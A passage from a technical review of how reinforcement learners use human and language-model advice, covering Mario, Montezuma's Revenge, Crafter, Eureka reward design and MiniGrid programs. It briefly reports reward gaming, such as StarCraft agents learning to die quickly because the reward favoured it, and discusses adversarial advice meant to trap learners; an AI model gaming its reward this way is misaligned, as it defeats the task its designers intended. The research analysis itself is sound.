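A misread sentence does limited harm, because the text affects only which moves the player tries in simulation. A bad move usually gets a low score there before the player makes it in the real game. The experiments don't show how well this protects against false advice, since the official manual was accurate, the shuffled words contained no advice and the newspaper sentences were irrelevant.

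This safety depends on a simulator that the program can save and restart at any point. A game of 100 steps took three hours on a desktop computer. The network starts every turn with all its weights at zero, so it has to relearn what "irrigate" means each turn from 500 simulated games. Branavan and colleagues found that keeping the weights between turns did not help, possibly because the game changes so much as it goes on.

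### Sorting advice from warnings

In *Mario Bros.*, a player runs to the right, collects coins and avoids enemies and chasms. For *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked five people to explain the game aloud to someone who knew nothing about it. People talked about objects, as in "jump on enemies", and never mentioned a distance, a speed or any other number. They gave both advice about what to do and warnings about what to avoid.

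To separate advice from warnings, they used sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive, neutral or negative. The software had been trained on film reviews. They treated positive and neutral sentences as advice and negative ones as warnings.

The sentiment classifier made many mistakes at first because Mario's world is violent. It classed "If you see a shell shooting at you, jump to avoid it" as negative, although the sentence is advice. Krening and colleagues corrected this by splitting each negative sentence into clauses and reclassifying the sentence as advice if at least half of the clauses were positive or neutral. Accuracy rose from 56% to 83% for free explanations, and from 50% to 86% for explanations in which people had to name one action per object.

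The second figure is less impressive than it looks because only 4 of the 44 sentences in that group were warnings. A filter that labeled every sentence as advice would have been right 91% of the time. The filter is more useful for free explanations, which contained more warnings.

The agent attaches each piece of advice to a type of object and keeps a separate table of Q-values for each type. For example, a person might advise moving right for coins and jumping right for enemies, and warn against moving left near coins and walking right into enemies. Each advised action starts with a marker of 2,000, and each action warned against starts with −2,000. The agent adds up the values for everything in view.

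| | Move right | Jump right | Move left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 2,000 | 0 | −2,000 |
| Enemy | −2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Total at first | 0 | 2,000 | −2,000 |
| Total after learning | −40 | 60 | −1 |

The agent follows the advice from the start. After following a piece of advice a fixed number of times (25, for example) with an object in a given position, it drops the marker and relies on its learned values. By then, it has learned that missing a coin matters much less than running into an enemy. It also learns where the advice applies. One agent advised to jump right at a Goomba, a common enemy, learned to do so when the Goomba was a moderate distance to the right, but not when it was directly overhead.

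If the filter wrongly classifies the warning "do not walk right into an enemy" as advice, Mario will walk into enemies until the count for each position runs out. This could do a lot of harm, since an enemy can be in many positions.

The learning experiments did not test this. The agents trained on answers to a survey in which people matched pictures of objects to a list of actions, so the researchers had already done the grounding. As with the KeepAway system, no agent learned directly from what people had said. People also gave advice in the survey that they had left out when speaking. Nobody mentioned chasms in the free explanations, although chasms killed Mario more often than anything else, but all five people gave advice about them in the survey.

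With the best advice about chasms, Mario still fell into about 16% of them after 400 trials, compared with 34% without advice. Krening also wrote adversarial advice, such as to stand still while an enemy approaches. Agents given adversarial advice about chasms soon did as well as agents without any. This fits the design, in which all advice expires.

Mediocre advice could be harder to recover from than adversarial advice, for instance when a coin was up and to the right of Mario. As with the key-and-door robot and the unlocked door, an agent whose advice works tolerably well has little reason to try anything else. The evidence is thin because it covers only a handful of agents in one situation, but it comes from an experiment rather than an argument.

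### Scoring actions against an instruction

*Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game in which the player must climb ladders, jump over skulls and collect keys, and almost no move earns points. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that a standard learner scored 0 after more than 200 million frames. The paper's own agent had a list of English commands to guide it, but it needed a purpose-built program to detect objects on the screen.

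Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to accept any instruction a person might type. They cut recordings of people playing the game into 2,708 three-second clips and paid online workers to write the instructions they would give a friend to play as shown in each clip. After removing useless sets, they had 6,870 descriptions, many of them rough, such as "ladder dwon and running this away".

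They used these to train a network called LEARN, which estimates the probability that a description fits a stretch of play. It receives the description and how often the player used each of the game's 18 actions, for example 60% down, 30% left and 10% nothing. Some training examples pair a clip's actions with its own description, while others pair them with another clip's description or pair a description with random actions.

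During reinforcement learning, LEARN estimates the probability that the agent's actions so far match the instruction. The potential is this probability minus the probability that they don't match, and the agent receives the change in potential as a shaping reward. Suppose the instruction is "climb down the ladder" and LEARN estimates a 60% probability of a match, so the potential is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If a few steps down raise the probability to 70%, the potential becomes 0.4, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the agent receives a reward of 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.196. If it then jumps around until the probability falls back to 60%, it receives a reward of 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.202.

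The agent therefore cannot gain from going back and forth. Goyal and colleagues also prove that the extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The potential depends on past actions as well as the current state, so their proof treats the action counts as part of the state. But they don't mention setting the potential to 0 at the end of an episode, and Grześ had shown that the guarantee can fail without this.

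Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 15 tasks in the game. In each task, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a certain place and nothing otherwise. Every task had three descriptions from different people, and the agents trained for 500,000 steps. Agents with language rewards completed 1,529 episodes on average, against 903 for agents without them. Goyal and colleagues call this a 60% improvement, though the increase between these averages is 69%. The agents with language rewards needed 28% fewer steps to reach 903 completed episodes.

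They learned significantly faster in 11 tasks, slower in one and about as fast in the other three. After training, their policies were significantly better in eight tasks, with no significant difference in the other seven.

One of the descriptions for the task that got worse was "Jump once then down". The reward from LEARN rose when the agent went down, but it rose just as much when the agent went left and hardly at all when the agent jumped. Goyal and colleagues suggest that players usually jump while moving left or right, and that people write "jump" for all three actions, so the network could not tell which action the word meant. The proof doesn't rule out this problem, because it guarantees that the best policy stays the same, not that the agent learns faster.

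Leaving a step out of an instruction could also remove its benefit. One task required going left and then down a ladder. Two of its descriptions mentioned both steps, and agents given those learned faster. The third mentioned only going left under the skulls, so LEARN penalised going down, and agents given that description learned no faster than those without one. Separately, Goyal and colleagues added random noise to the potential in one task, and the agents still did better than those without language. However, random noise is much less harmful than a consistent misreading because it averages out.

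LEARN does not take the screen as input, so the instruction "Jump over the skull while going to the left" only encourages frequent jumping and moving left, wherever the skull is. It also ignores the order of actions, so it cannot distinguish "left, then down" from "down, then left". It still works, probably because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction. Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023) extended LEARN in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and report that their agents completed the 15 tasks more often on average than agents using the original.

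### Learning to follow a coach first

LEARN acquires the language from descriptions of other people's play, but an agent can also learn it by practising. *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2022) divides training into a phase for learning to follow advice and a phase for using advice on new tasks.

In the first phase, the agent practises simple tasks and earns reward for doing what a coach tells it, such as "go left". This is much easier to learn than a whole task. The agent then uses simple advice to learn more abstract kinds. A coach gives both at once, for instance the next move and the subgoal "Open the blue door". An agent that understands the simple advice carries out the task, and a second agent learns to take the same actions from the subgoal alone.

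In the second phase, a person coaches the agent through a new task. A new policy then learns to take the same actions without advice. Watkins and colleagues call this step distillation. In one version, the agent tries the task alone and the coach comments afterwards, so the coach doesn't have to watch in real time. In tests on a grid world, mazes and a simulated four-legged robot, Watkins and colleagues report that agents learned new tasks with 20 times less human supervision than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

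This method uses good advice efficiently but gives the agent little protection against bad advice. The final policy copies what the agent did under coaching, whether or not those actions earned any reward. If a coach sends the key-and-door robot to fetch a useless key, the robot will learn to fetch it. Watkins and colleagues assume a fixed coach and do not model the coach's mistakes.

Another team extended the paper's code with its own way of distilling advice and described the work on a web page with the same title, *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*. The team objects that the advice in the code is "not rich at all", because most of it is pairs of numbers that give a direction or a position. The language subgoals are in the grid world and refer to a small set of objects and actions.

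### Learning the language again for each game

Each of these systems had to learn English, or a useful fragment of it, within a single game. The KeepAway parser could translate only into a language about soccer, so a different task would need hundreds of new sentence pairs. LEARN linked words to the 18 actions of one Atari game, and another game would mean paying for thousands of new descriptions. The Civilization player needed no labelled examples, but it needed a simulator and relearned the manual's vocabulary on every turn.

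Software already trained on other English text helped only in part. The sentiment software in the Mario study could handle a lot of English, but it had learned from film reviews that shooting and enemies are negative, which didn't help it tell whether a sentence about them was a warning. Krening and colleagues considered retraining it on the language of games, but saw that people would then have to stick to game vocabulary, and the aim was to let them speak naturally. Goyal and colleagues tried word and sentence representations that other researchers had trained on large collections of text. These can show that "hop" is close to "jump", but not which of the 18 buttons makes the character jump.

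Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, found the same limits across the field. Most projects generated sentences from templates with a small vocabulary instead of using human language, partly because reinforcement learning needs so many trials that collecting enough human instructions was impractical. The collections of real text that researchers did use were mostly small.

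The survey separates tasks that consist of following language from tasks where language only helps. The Civilization player and LEARN mainly involve tasks of the second kind, since an agent can win the game or reach the ladder without reading anything. The reward still defines success in these tasks, even if the text is wrong or missing. When the task is to follow an instruction, an agent that misreads it attempts a different task, as it would if its specification were a wrong formula.

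Luketina and colleagues argued that it was time to use language models trained on large general collections of text. Such a model learns that "scorpion" and "spider" appear in similar contexts, and it might already represent the fact that keys open doors. An agent could then start with knowledge that Goyal's network had to get from paid workers, and could look up the rest in manuals and wikis. They expected grounding to remain a significant challenge, because an agent that knows keys open doors must still work out which pixels on the screen are the key.

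## Language models as advisors to learning agents

A language model trained on general text already associates keys with doors and irrigation with farmland, as Luketina and colleagues had hoped. Designers therefore no longer have to collect thousands of descriptions of one game before an agent can use a sentence of English. From 2023, researchers also used language models to write the advice, which an observer had written in RATLE. A language model needs only a written description of the task and can produce more suggestions on request.

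A language model has usually never acted in the environment it gives advice about. Its suggestions reflect what is common in text, and a particular game may work differently. In most of the earlier experiments, the designers knew their advice was sensible or had made it bad on purpose, but a language model's advice contains unintended mistakes that nobody has identified.

### Goals to practise

In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) studied what an agent could usefully practise before it has a task. Rewarding the agent for anything new works poorly in a large world, because most new things are useless. Their method, ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models), rewards the agent for reaching goals that a language model suggests.

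Their main test was Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights off enemies.

1. A program describes the agent's surroundings in words and lists the verbs it can use.
2. Codex, a model from OpenAI, receives this text with the question "What do you do?" and replies with goals, such as chopping a tree.
3. After the agent acts, another program describes what it has just done.
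4. A smaller language model turns the description and each goal into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. The agent earns a reward if the description is close enough to any of the goals.

The similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the goals are "chop tree" and "drink water". If the agent chops a tree and the similarities are 0.95 and 0.2, it receives a reward of 0.95. If it attacks a cow and neither similarity reaches 0.8, it receives no reward. The agent can receive a reward for each goal only once per episode, because otherwise it could keep chopping trees for more reward.

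Agents trained this way unlocked about six achievements per episode, compared with fewer than three for agents that sought novelty and about nine for agents rewarded for exactly the right goals. Du and colleagues had made the game harder by letting the agent attempt nonsense such as eating a zombie, which makes a model's common sense more useful. They had also made it easier by weakening the enemies and halving the wood needed for a table.

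They then sorted the goals by quality:

| Goal | Share of suggestions | Share of goals that earned a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the situation, such as chopping a tree when none is in view | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense, such as drinking a tree | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in the game, such as building a house | 5.0% | 0% |

About a third of the suggestions were bad, but some mistakes did much more harm than others. An agent cannot chop a tree that isn't there, so it almost never earned a reward for goals like that. But it can attempt something silly with an object in front of it, which probably explains why silly goals made up twice as large a share of the rewarded goals as of the suggestions. Nearly a third of the rewarded goals therefore taught the agent something useless.

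Omitting a useful goal can harm an agent's learning more than suggesting a silly one. Codex's suggestions never included making a wooden pickaxe, so the agents had no incentive to learn it, however long they trained. Du and colleagues proposed adding a reward for novelty, or giving the model a record of what the agent had already achieved.

The same problem appeared in Housekeep, a simulator in which a robot puts misplaced objects where they belong. A model answered yes or no to whether each object belonged in each place. It rejected 88% to 94% of the wrong places in the four test rooms, but accepted only 50% to 88% of the right ones. Each object has few right places, so one wrong "no" can leave the robot with no reason to put an object where it belongs. The robots did much better in the two rooms where the model recognised more than 85% of the right places. Some of the answers counted as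 mistakes were matters of taste, such as putting a vase on the living-room table.

After this practice phase, the agents had to learn seven real tasks in Crafter. Continuing to train the same network worked badly, so Du and colleagues trained a new agent and let the practised one choose half of the new agent's exploratory moves. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks, although results varied widely between runs. Bad suggestions can waste exploratory moves, but the new agent learns its Q-values from the task's own reward.

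### Reward functions written by a model

A model can also write the reward function itself. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) automated the trial and error of reward design by having GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots as Python programs. They cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were not the best possible.

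1. GPT-4 receives the part of the simulator's code that defines the robot's state and actions, and a sentence that states the task.
2. It writes 16 reward programs.
3. A standard learner trains a policy with each program, and the system scores each policy by the task's own measure, such as the success rate.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program with a report on its training and writes 16 revised versions.

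The system repeats this for five rounds and restarts the whole search five times, for up to 400 training runs per task. This is feasible because the simulator runs on graphics processors, which can make policy training up to a thousand times faster.

Some of the programs crash. If half of them did, the chance that all 16 in a round would crash is about 1 in 65,000, and in the experiments the first round always contained at least one that ran. The report on training lists how each part of the reward changed over time. If one part stays at the same value, the policy isn't learning anything from it, which can't be seen from the final score alone. When Ma and colleagues left out this breakdown and gave GPT-4 only the score, performance on one set of nine tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

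One published example is a reward function for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. The first version adds the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, which rewards the hand for keeping its fingers away. A later version replaces the distance with e^(−10 × distance), which is highest when the fingers touch the object.

The later version also adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast, which looks wrong too. The penalty is 0 up to a speed of 0.5 and 0.2 × e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) above it, so it shrinks as the object speeds up. It is about 0.2 just above a speed of 0.5, 0.016 at a speed of 1, and almost 0 at a speed of 2. Eureka keeps whatever raises the score, without checking that a term does what its name suggests.

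Ma and colleagues tested 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot and report that Eureka beat rewards written by experts on 83% of them, with an average improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, it matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks of one benchmark and 15 of the 20 tasks of the other. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the headline figure appears to include ties. The learner's settings favoured the experts, because other researchers had tuned them for the expert rewards, but Eureka could pick from hundreds of reward programs using the same measure that decided the comparison. Its first attempts were worse than the experts' rewards, so the result is evidence for the search as a whole more than for GPT-4's judgement on a single try.

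When Eureka started its search from a reward written by a person, it did better on every task tested than either that reward or Eureka starting without a human reward. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers know which quantities matter but are not as good at combining them.

### When the reward changes the task

Eureka's learner cannot reject GPT-4's advice within a training run. GPT-4 can write any reward formula, so the guarantee for potential-based rewards does not apply, and a mistake in the code can change which policy is best. A person or program outside the learner then has to catch the mistake. Eureka uses the task's score for this, which works only if the mistake lowers the score.

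A score can also leave out something people care about. Ma and colleagues had a person write comments in place of the automatic report while GPT-4 designed a reward for a humanoid learning to run. The resulting runner was slightly slower than the one from the automatic search, but its gait was steadier and safer. A large majority of the twenty people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

People who write rewards by hand make similar mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014) trained a StarCraft soldier to fight an enemy that always wins at close range. The soldier lost 0.3 points per step, and its final reward was the difference in health between the two fighters. It lost 300 points if it avoided the enemy for all 1,000 steps, but only about 15 in total if it ran at the enemy and died. Some agents learned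 to die as fast as possible, even though shooting the enemy from behind a barrier could earn about 20 points.

Winning was still the best policy under this reward, but a quick death scored much better than the soldiers' early behaviour. A larger penalty would have made death the best policy. If winning takes 100 steps longer than dying, any penalty above 0.65 points per step is enough. A single number in a generated program can cause this, and the program will still run without an error message.

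A language model can also derive the extra rewards from a text. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu et al., 2023) did this for Atari games, using their instruction manuals. In the Civilization player, the manual affected only which moves the player tried in simulation. A misreading does more harm when it affects the reward, because the agent then learns to do what the misreading rewards.

### A program of advice

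In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had a language model write a program that recommends actions. The program is written in RLang, a formal language for giving reinforcement learners partial knowledge about a task, and uses two of its constructs. A *feature* calculates something from what the agent sees, such as whether a key is directly ahead, and a *policy* picks an action from the features.

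The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 the documentation of RLang, including its grammar and example programs. They also described the task, the agent's senses and actions, and sometimes a strategy. They ran each program the model wrote and watched it. When one failed, they described the failure to the model in English and asked for a new version. The easiest task needed no corrections and the longest needed about six, so a person still helped check and refine the advice.

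The tasks come from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In the simplest, the agent walks to a goal square. In the next, it picks up a key and unlocks a door. In a longer one, it must also drop the key and fetch a box from the next room, and in the longest it has to unblock the door first. The agent earns a reward only for finishing, and it sees only a seven-by-seven window of squares.

For the key and the door, the program checks its rules in order. If a locked door is directly ahead, it tries to open the door. If a key is directly ahead, it picks up the key. If a key is in view, it walks towards the key. Otherwise, it walks towards a door if one is in view, and follows the wall if not.

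According to a comment in the program, the agent already holds the key when it sets off for the door, but no rule checks this in the shortened version that Kadkol and Wong print. If the key is behind the agent and the door is in front, the agent walks to the door without the key. It then tries to open the door forever, because its observation never changes. Kadkol and Wong report similar failures with other programs, where the agent walked in circles or alternated between the same few actions.

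### Learning from the program without copying it

Kadkol and Wong first ran each program many times and trained a deep Q-network on only the successful runs to give it a head start. When normal training began, the network chose half of the agent's moves, the program chose a quarter, and the remaining quarter were random. The combined share of program and random moves fell from 50% to 5% over the first fifth of training, so the program still chose 2.5% of the moves after that.

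On the three tasks with objects, a standard network without advice earned almost no reward for most of training, while the networks that started with advice improved early. All results are averages of five runs.

But the network had seen only the actions the program took, so it also learned to prefer the program's mistakes. Kadkol and Wong therefore tried a second method, the *value warm start*.

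1. They train a second network to imitate the program using only what the agent can see.
2. They run the imitator for 200 episodes, including failures, and record the discounted reward that followed each view.
3. They train a third network to predict that reward.
4. They copy the prediction into the Q-network as the starting value of every action.

Suppose the reward for the box is 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the imitator usually needs 50 more moves after picking up the key. When it picks up the key, a successful run is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If half of the runs succeed, every action in that state starts with a value of about 0.30. These initial values mark holding the key as promising but don't favor any particular next action.

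With a table of Q-values, Wiewiora's result would make this equivalent to potential-based shaping. The program's outputs would be the potential, so its mistakes could not change the best policy. With a neural network, the equivalence holds only in part.

### What poor programs did

To test the methods with poor advice, Kadkol and Wong took a program that solves the task with the box and replaced one or two of its rules with random moves. The program had full information about the room and ready-made commands such as "go to the key", while the learner saw only its usual window. The table gives the average reward of the damaged program alone and the progress of a learner that started from that program's values.

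| Rule replaced with random moves | Program alone | Learner with a value warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door, or pick up the key | About 0.88 | About 0.9 within 500,000 steps |
| Walk to the door | About 0.56 | Similar, with a short delay |
| Walk to the box | About 0.2 | Similar reward only near the end of training |

A network without advice stayed near 0 throughout. When two rules were random, most learners still did well within 1 to 1.5 million steps. The slowest, whose program walked at random towards both the door and the box, levelled off at about 0.6.

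The first method did much worse with the same programs. Its agents began well because they copied the program, but they fell to almost 0 between 500,000 and a million steps. When one rule was damaged, they reached only 0.4 to 0.7 after two million steps. Training overwrote the copied behaviour before the agents had learned anything better. Since both methods used the program for exploration in the same way, the difference must come from the starting values.

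Random moves are a mild mistake because they sometimes bring the agent to the box anyway. A rule that always led away from the box would be a harder test, and a language model can easily write such a rule. Kadkol and Wong also compared their agents with a learner that failed completely, so the experiments don't show how much of the benefit came from the starting values and how much from letting the program choose some of the moves.

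### Spending a limited budget of advice

Getting a program from the model takes a few requests before training. If the agent instead asks the model about each move, it may need thousands of requests, and every answer takes time and money. Torrey and Taylor (2013) studied when to give advice before language models were used as advisors. In *Teaching on a Budget*, a trained agent teaches another by recommending actions, but it can do so only a fixed number of times.

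The main test in Torrey and Taylor's study was Pac-Man, in which the player collects food in a maze while four ghosts give chase. The student trained for 1,000 games, and the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. Torrey and Taylor compared four ways of deciding when the teacher should give advice.

- **Early advising** uses it all on the first 1,000 moves.
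- **Importance advising** saves it for situations where the choice matters. The teacher measures importance as the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values. If the best move is worth 900 and the worst 400, the importance is 500; if they are worth 900 and 895, it is 5.
- **Mistake correcting** also requires the student to announce its move, and the teacher speaks up only if it disagrees.
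- **Predictive advising** replaces the announcement with a program that predicts the student's move from its earlier behaviour.

Mistake correcting worked best, and importance advising did slightly better than early advising. For students that described the game with seven carefully designed features, early advising was no better than no advice. In predictive advising, the teacher predicted the student's move correctly about 80% to 86% of the time when the two used the same features, and the method also beat importance advising. In Mountain Car, a simpler task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the teacher was right only about half the time, and predictive advising no longer beat importance advising. Torrey and Taylor reported the best of ten importance thresholds for each teacher and student. This gives importance advising some advantage over early advising,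 which has no threshold to tune.

Teachers also helped students that had a better description of the game than they did, and those students went on to outplay their teachers. Because a student treats advised actions as lucky exploratory moves, it can later replace them with actions that earn more reward.

The starting Q-values affected how much advice helped. With high starting values, a student keeps trying new actions before it repeats the advised one, so Torrey and Taylor used low values. High values suit an advisor who supplies the starting values and is unsure of them.

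Torrey and Taylor used teachers that had mastered the game, and did not consider teacher mistakes an important issue in their setting. A language model has no Q-values from practice, so it cannot measure the importance of a state as those teachers did. The learner has to decide when to ask for advice.

### When an answer could change the decision

Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent should base its decision to ask a language model for advice on whether the answer could change what it does, not on whether the situation is unfamiliar.

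Suppose the key-and-door robot has three sets of Q-values, A, B and C, that all fit its experience, and it considers them equally likely. It compares them in a new state and in a familiar one.

| | New state: north | New state: east | Familiar state: north | Familiar state: east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 50 | 64 |

In the new state, the estimates for north range from 20 to 80, so the robot knows very little about what will happen. But all three estimates favour north, so the robot would go north even if the advisor recommended east. Asking the advisor therefore has no value.

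The familiar state looks much more certain, but its estimates disagree about the best move. On average north is worth 50 and east 48, so the robot goes north. If C is right, that loses it 14 points. An advisor who is always right would therefore add 14 / 3, or about 4.7 points, on average. If the advisor is right only 70% of the time, its advice to go east gains 14 points in 0.7 of the cases where C is right and loses 10 points in 0.3 of the other cases, for an average gain of 3.3 − 2.0 = 1.3 points. At 60%, the gain is only 0.1. If the robot loses 1 point for each question, it should ask an advisor who is right 70% of the time but not one who is right 60% of the time.

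Shihab and colleagues built a controller that follows this logic. Before querying the language model, the controller predicts which answers the model might give and what the agent would do after each one, including cases where the agent would reject the answer or could not read it. It then estimates how much better those decisions would be than the ones the agent would make without help. It subtracts an allowance for error in this estimate and queries the model only if the remainder is at least the price of the call.

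This approach can't account for possibilities that the learner's estimates leave out. Suppose someone has left the door unlocked, but none of the robot's estimates allows for that. Fetching the key is the best plan under all of them, so the robot puts the value of asking at 0, although a single sentence about the door would more than double its reward.

### Results of asking selectively

Shihab and colleagues tested the controller in BabyAI, a grid world with simple instructions, on two tasks where the agent has to go to an object. The advisors were the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. The table shows the average return on one of the tasks with the smaller model, over 20 runs of 60 episodes each.

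| When the agent asks | Return | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 |
| At every step | 0.056 | 3,408 |
| When it is uncertain | 0.087 | 557 |
| When the predicted gain exceeds the price, with no allowance for error | 0.117 | 139 |
| The same, with an allowance calibrated on test runs | 0.122 | 75 |
| The same, with the allowance that the proof requires | 0.093 | 0 |

Asking at every step was worse than never asking, because the model's mistaken advice kept overriding a policy that was improving. The calibrated controller did about 30% better than an agent without advice, making 75 calls in 60 episodes. The larger model gave nearly identical results. Shihab and colleagues proved that the controller never asks a question worth less than it costs, but the proof requires an allowance so large that the controller never asks at all, as the last row shows.

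They report several negative results. On the other task, the calibrated controller did no better than an agent without advice, but made about 60 calls. In a visual task that the learner could already solve, it made 90 calls for no benefit. Its allowance was supposed to cover the error in 90% of cases, but covered it in only 47% of the cases where the controller predicted a gain. A separate calibration for those cases raised this to 85%.

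The strongest evidence against the controller's timing came from a comparison that kept the number of calls the same and changed only when the agent made them. The controller beat random timing only with the smaller model on one task. It did no better than a schedule that made the same number of calls on the earliest steps, as in Torrey and Taylor's early advising. The evidence therefore supports asking for a little advice early, but not the claim that the controller can pick the right moments. The benefit also shrank with more training and was no longer statistically significant after 500 episodes.

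Choosing when to ask for advice worked in an artificial task where Shihab and colleagues could calculate exactly what each question was worth. Their controller asked 0.12 questions per episode, against 7.8 for an agent that always asked, and closed 47% of the gap between no advice and perfect advice. The idea seems sound, but the estimates of each question's value in the more realistic tasks were not good enough to show it.

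Other systems use simpler rules. *MIRA* (2026) stores the model's suggestions in a memory and requests new ones only after the stored ones have been almost useless for several episodes in a row. An agent with a tolerable policy might therefore never request advice on finding a better one. *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a memory and calls the model infrequently. It adds the advice to the *advantage*, the estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. The added term becomes negligible once the policy does better than the advice.

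### Confident mistakes

Shihab and colleagues warn against relying on a model's confidence or on repeated queries to filter out bad advice. Confidence often has little to do with whether the model is right, and repeating the same prompt tends to produce the same mistake, so ten identical answers may be no more reliable than one. *MIRA* screens suggestions before storing them, but it still lets through some mistakes that the model makes with high confidence.

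Shihab and colleagues instead compare each suggestion with the agent's own estimates. The agent keeps a lowest and a highest plausible value for every action, and it follows advice only if the advised action's lowest value is within a set tolerance of the highest value of any action. Suppose the tolerance is 10, the advised action is worth between 40 and 60, and another is worth between 45 and 70. The agent ignores the advice because 40 is 30 below 70. It would follow the same advice if the tolerance were 30, or if further learning narrowed the ranges enough to bring that gap down to 10.

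The ranges are widest at the start of training, so this test rejects the most advice when the learner knows least and needs it most. When the researchers corrupted half of the model's answers, the test accepted about 47% of the corrupted ones and only about 65% of the correct ones. Rejecting good advice lowered the agents' return at least as much as following bad advice did. Switching the test off raised the return by 0.022 on one task and 0.026 on the other, although the first gain was barely distinguishable from chance.

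Error rates depend heavily on the model. Du and colleagues used Codex and other models that are now several generations old, and found that larger models made considerably better suggestions. The Qwen models are recent but small. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is far more capable, but some of its programs still needed correction.

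## How a learner should treat advice that may be wrong

The effect of wrong advice on a learner depends mostly on where the advice enters. The table describes a method as preserving the best policy if wrong advice cannot change which policy earns the most of the task's own reward.

| Method | Where the advice enters | Best policy preserved? | What wrong advice costs | What makes the learner drop it |
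|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice Taker | Premises of a deduction | There is no reward to define one | The same mistake every time | Nothing; the teacher has to delete the sentence |
| Rules inserted into a network | New units that raise Q-values | No proof | Bad moves and inflated estimates | Training, for as long as the agent keeps trying the advised move |
| Soft constraints in soccer | Penalties in the calculation of Q-values | No proof | Poorer examples early on | Contrary data and a shrinking penalty |
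| Potential-based shaping | Extra reward | Yes | Slower learning, sometimes far slower | Nothing has to, because the extra rewards cancel out |
| PIES | Choice of action only | Yes, once the advice has faded | Worse results until then | A fixed schedule |
| Temporal logic as advice | Order of exploration | Yes, if each move always has the same result | Time spent in the wrong places | The learner runs out of untried actions |
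| Game manual in English | Moves tried in simulation | No proof | Wasted simulations | Low simulated scores |
| Reward written by a language model | The reward itself | No | The agent learns the wrong behaviour | A search outside the learner tries other rewards |
| Shield | List of permitted moves | Not if the rule is wrong | Permanent loss of good moves | Only a person can remove the rule |

A "yes" in the third column means only that the learner can still find the best policy. The search may take millions of tries, as when the robot's designer gave low potentials to the squares around the door. The soccer learners had no such guarantee, but they recovered from reversed tips within 5,000 games.

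Some learners drop advice when evidence counts against it, and others drop it on a schedule. Learners that use evidence can keep good advice, but they have to try both the advice and the alternatives to collect that evidence. A schedule avoids this testing but removes good advice as quickly as bad.

### False, incomplete, misunderstood and adversarial advice

False advice recommends something that doesn't work as well as the advisor thinks. Ordinary learning from reward corrects it if the bad results come quickly. If the results are tolerable, as with the useless key, the learner also needs deliberate exploration, which R-max and high starting values provide.

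Incomplete advice is correct but leaves something out. "Avoid taking points" is right for nearly every hand of hearts, so a player who drops it after one exception does worse. The learner should keep the rule and add the exception, as the soccer group's later method allows. Advice can also leave out a useful option, like the wooden pickaxe that Codex never suggested. Weighing the suggestions differently doesn't help in that case, so the learner needs its own reasons to explore.

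A program can misinterpret correct advice. In the Atari experiments, "Jump once then down" slowed learning because the network could not determine which action "jump" meant. Poor results look the same whether the advice or its interpretation was wrong, so a learner that responds by relying less on the advisor may discount correct advice. It is better to show the advisor how the program interpreted the advice. This is easy when the interpretation is a rule or a formula, but much harder when it exists only as weights in a network.

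Adversarial advice is meant to do harm. Researchers have mostly tested it by reversing good advice, such as by telling an agent to visit every nail or to stand still as an enemy approaches. Such advice fails immediately. A competent adversary would instead recommend something that earns a fairly high reward but keeps the learner away from something better. Only a limit on the advice's influence that holds whatever the advice says protects against this, such as a guarantee that learning with the advice preserves the best policy, combined with continued exploration.

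### Treating advice as votes

Several methods weigh advice explicitly. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, have a person label some of the agent's actions "right" or "wrong". The agent assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is a good one is

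C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8 and two more votes for the action than against it, this gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Only the difference matters, so five votes for and three against count the same as two for and none against. Each additional vote for the action multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so a lead of two votes makes them 16 to 1.

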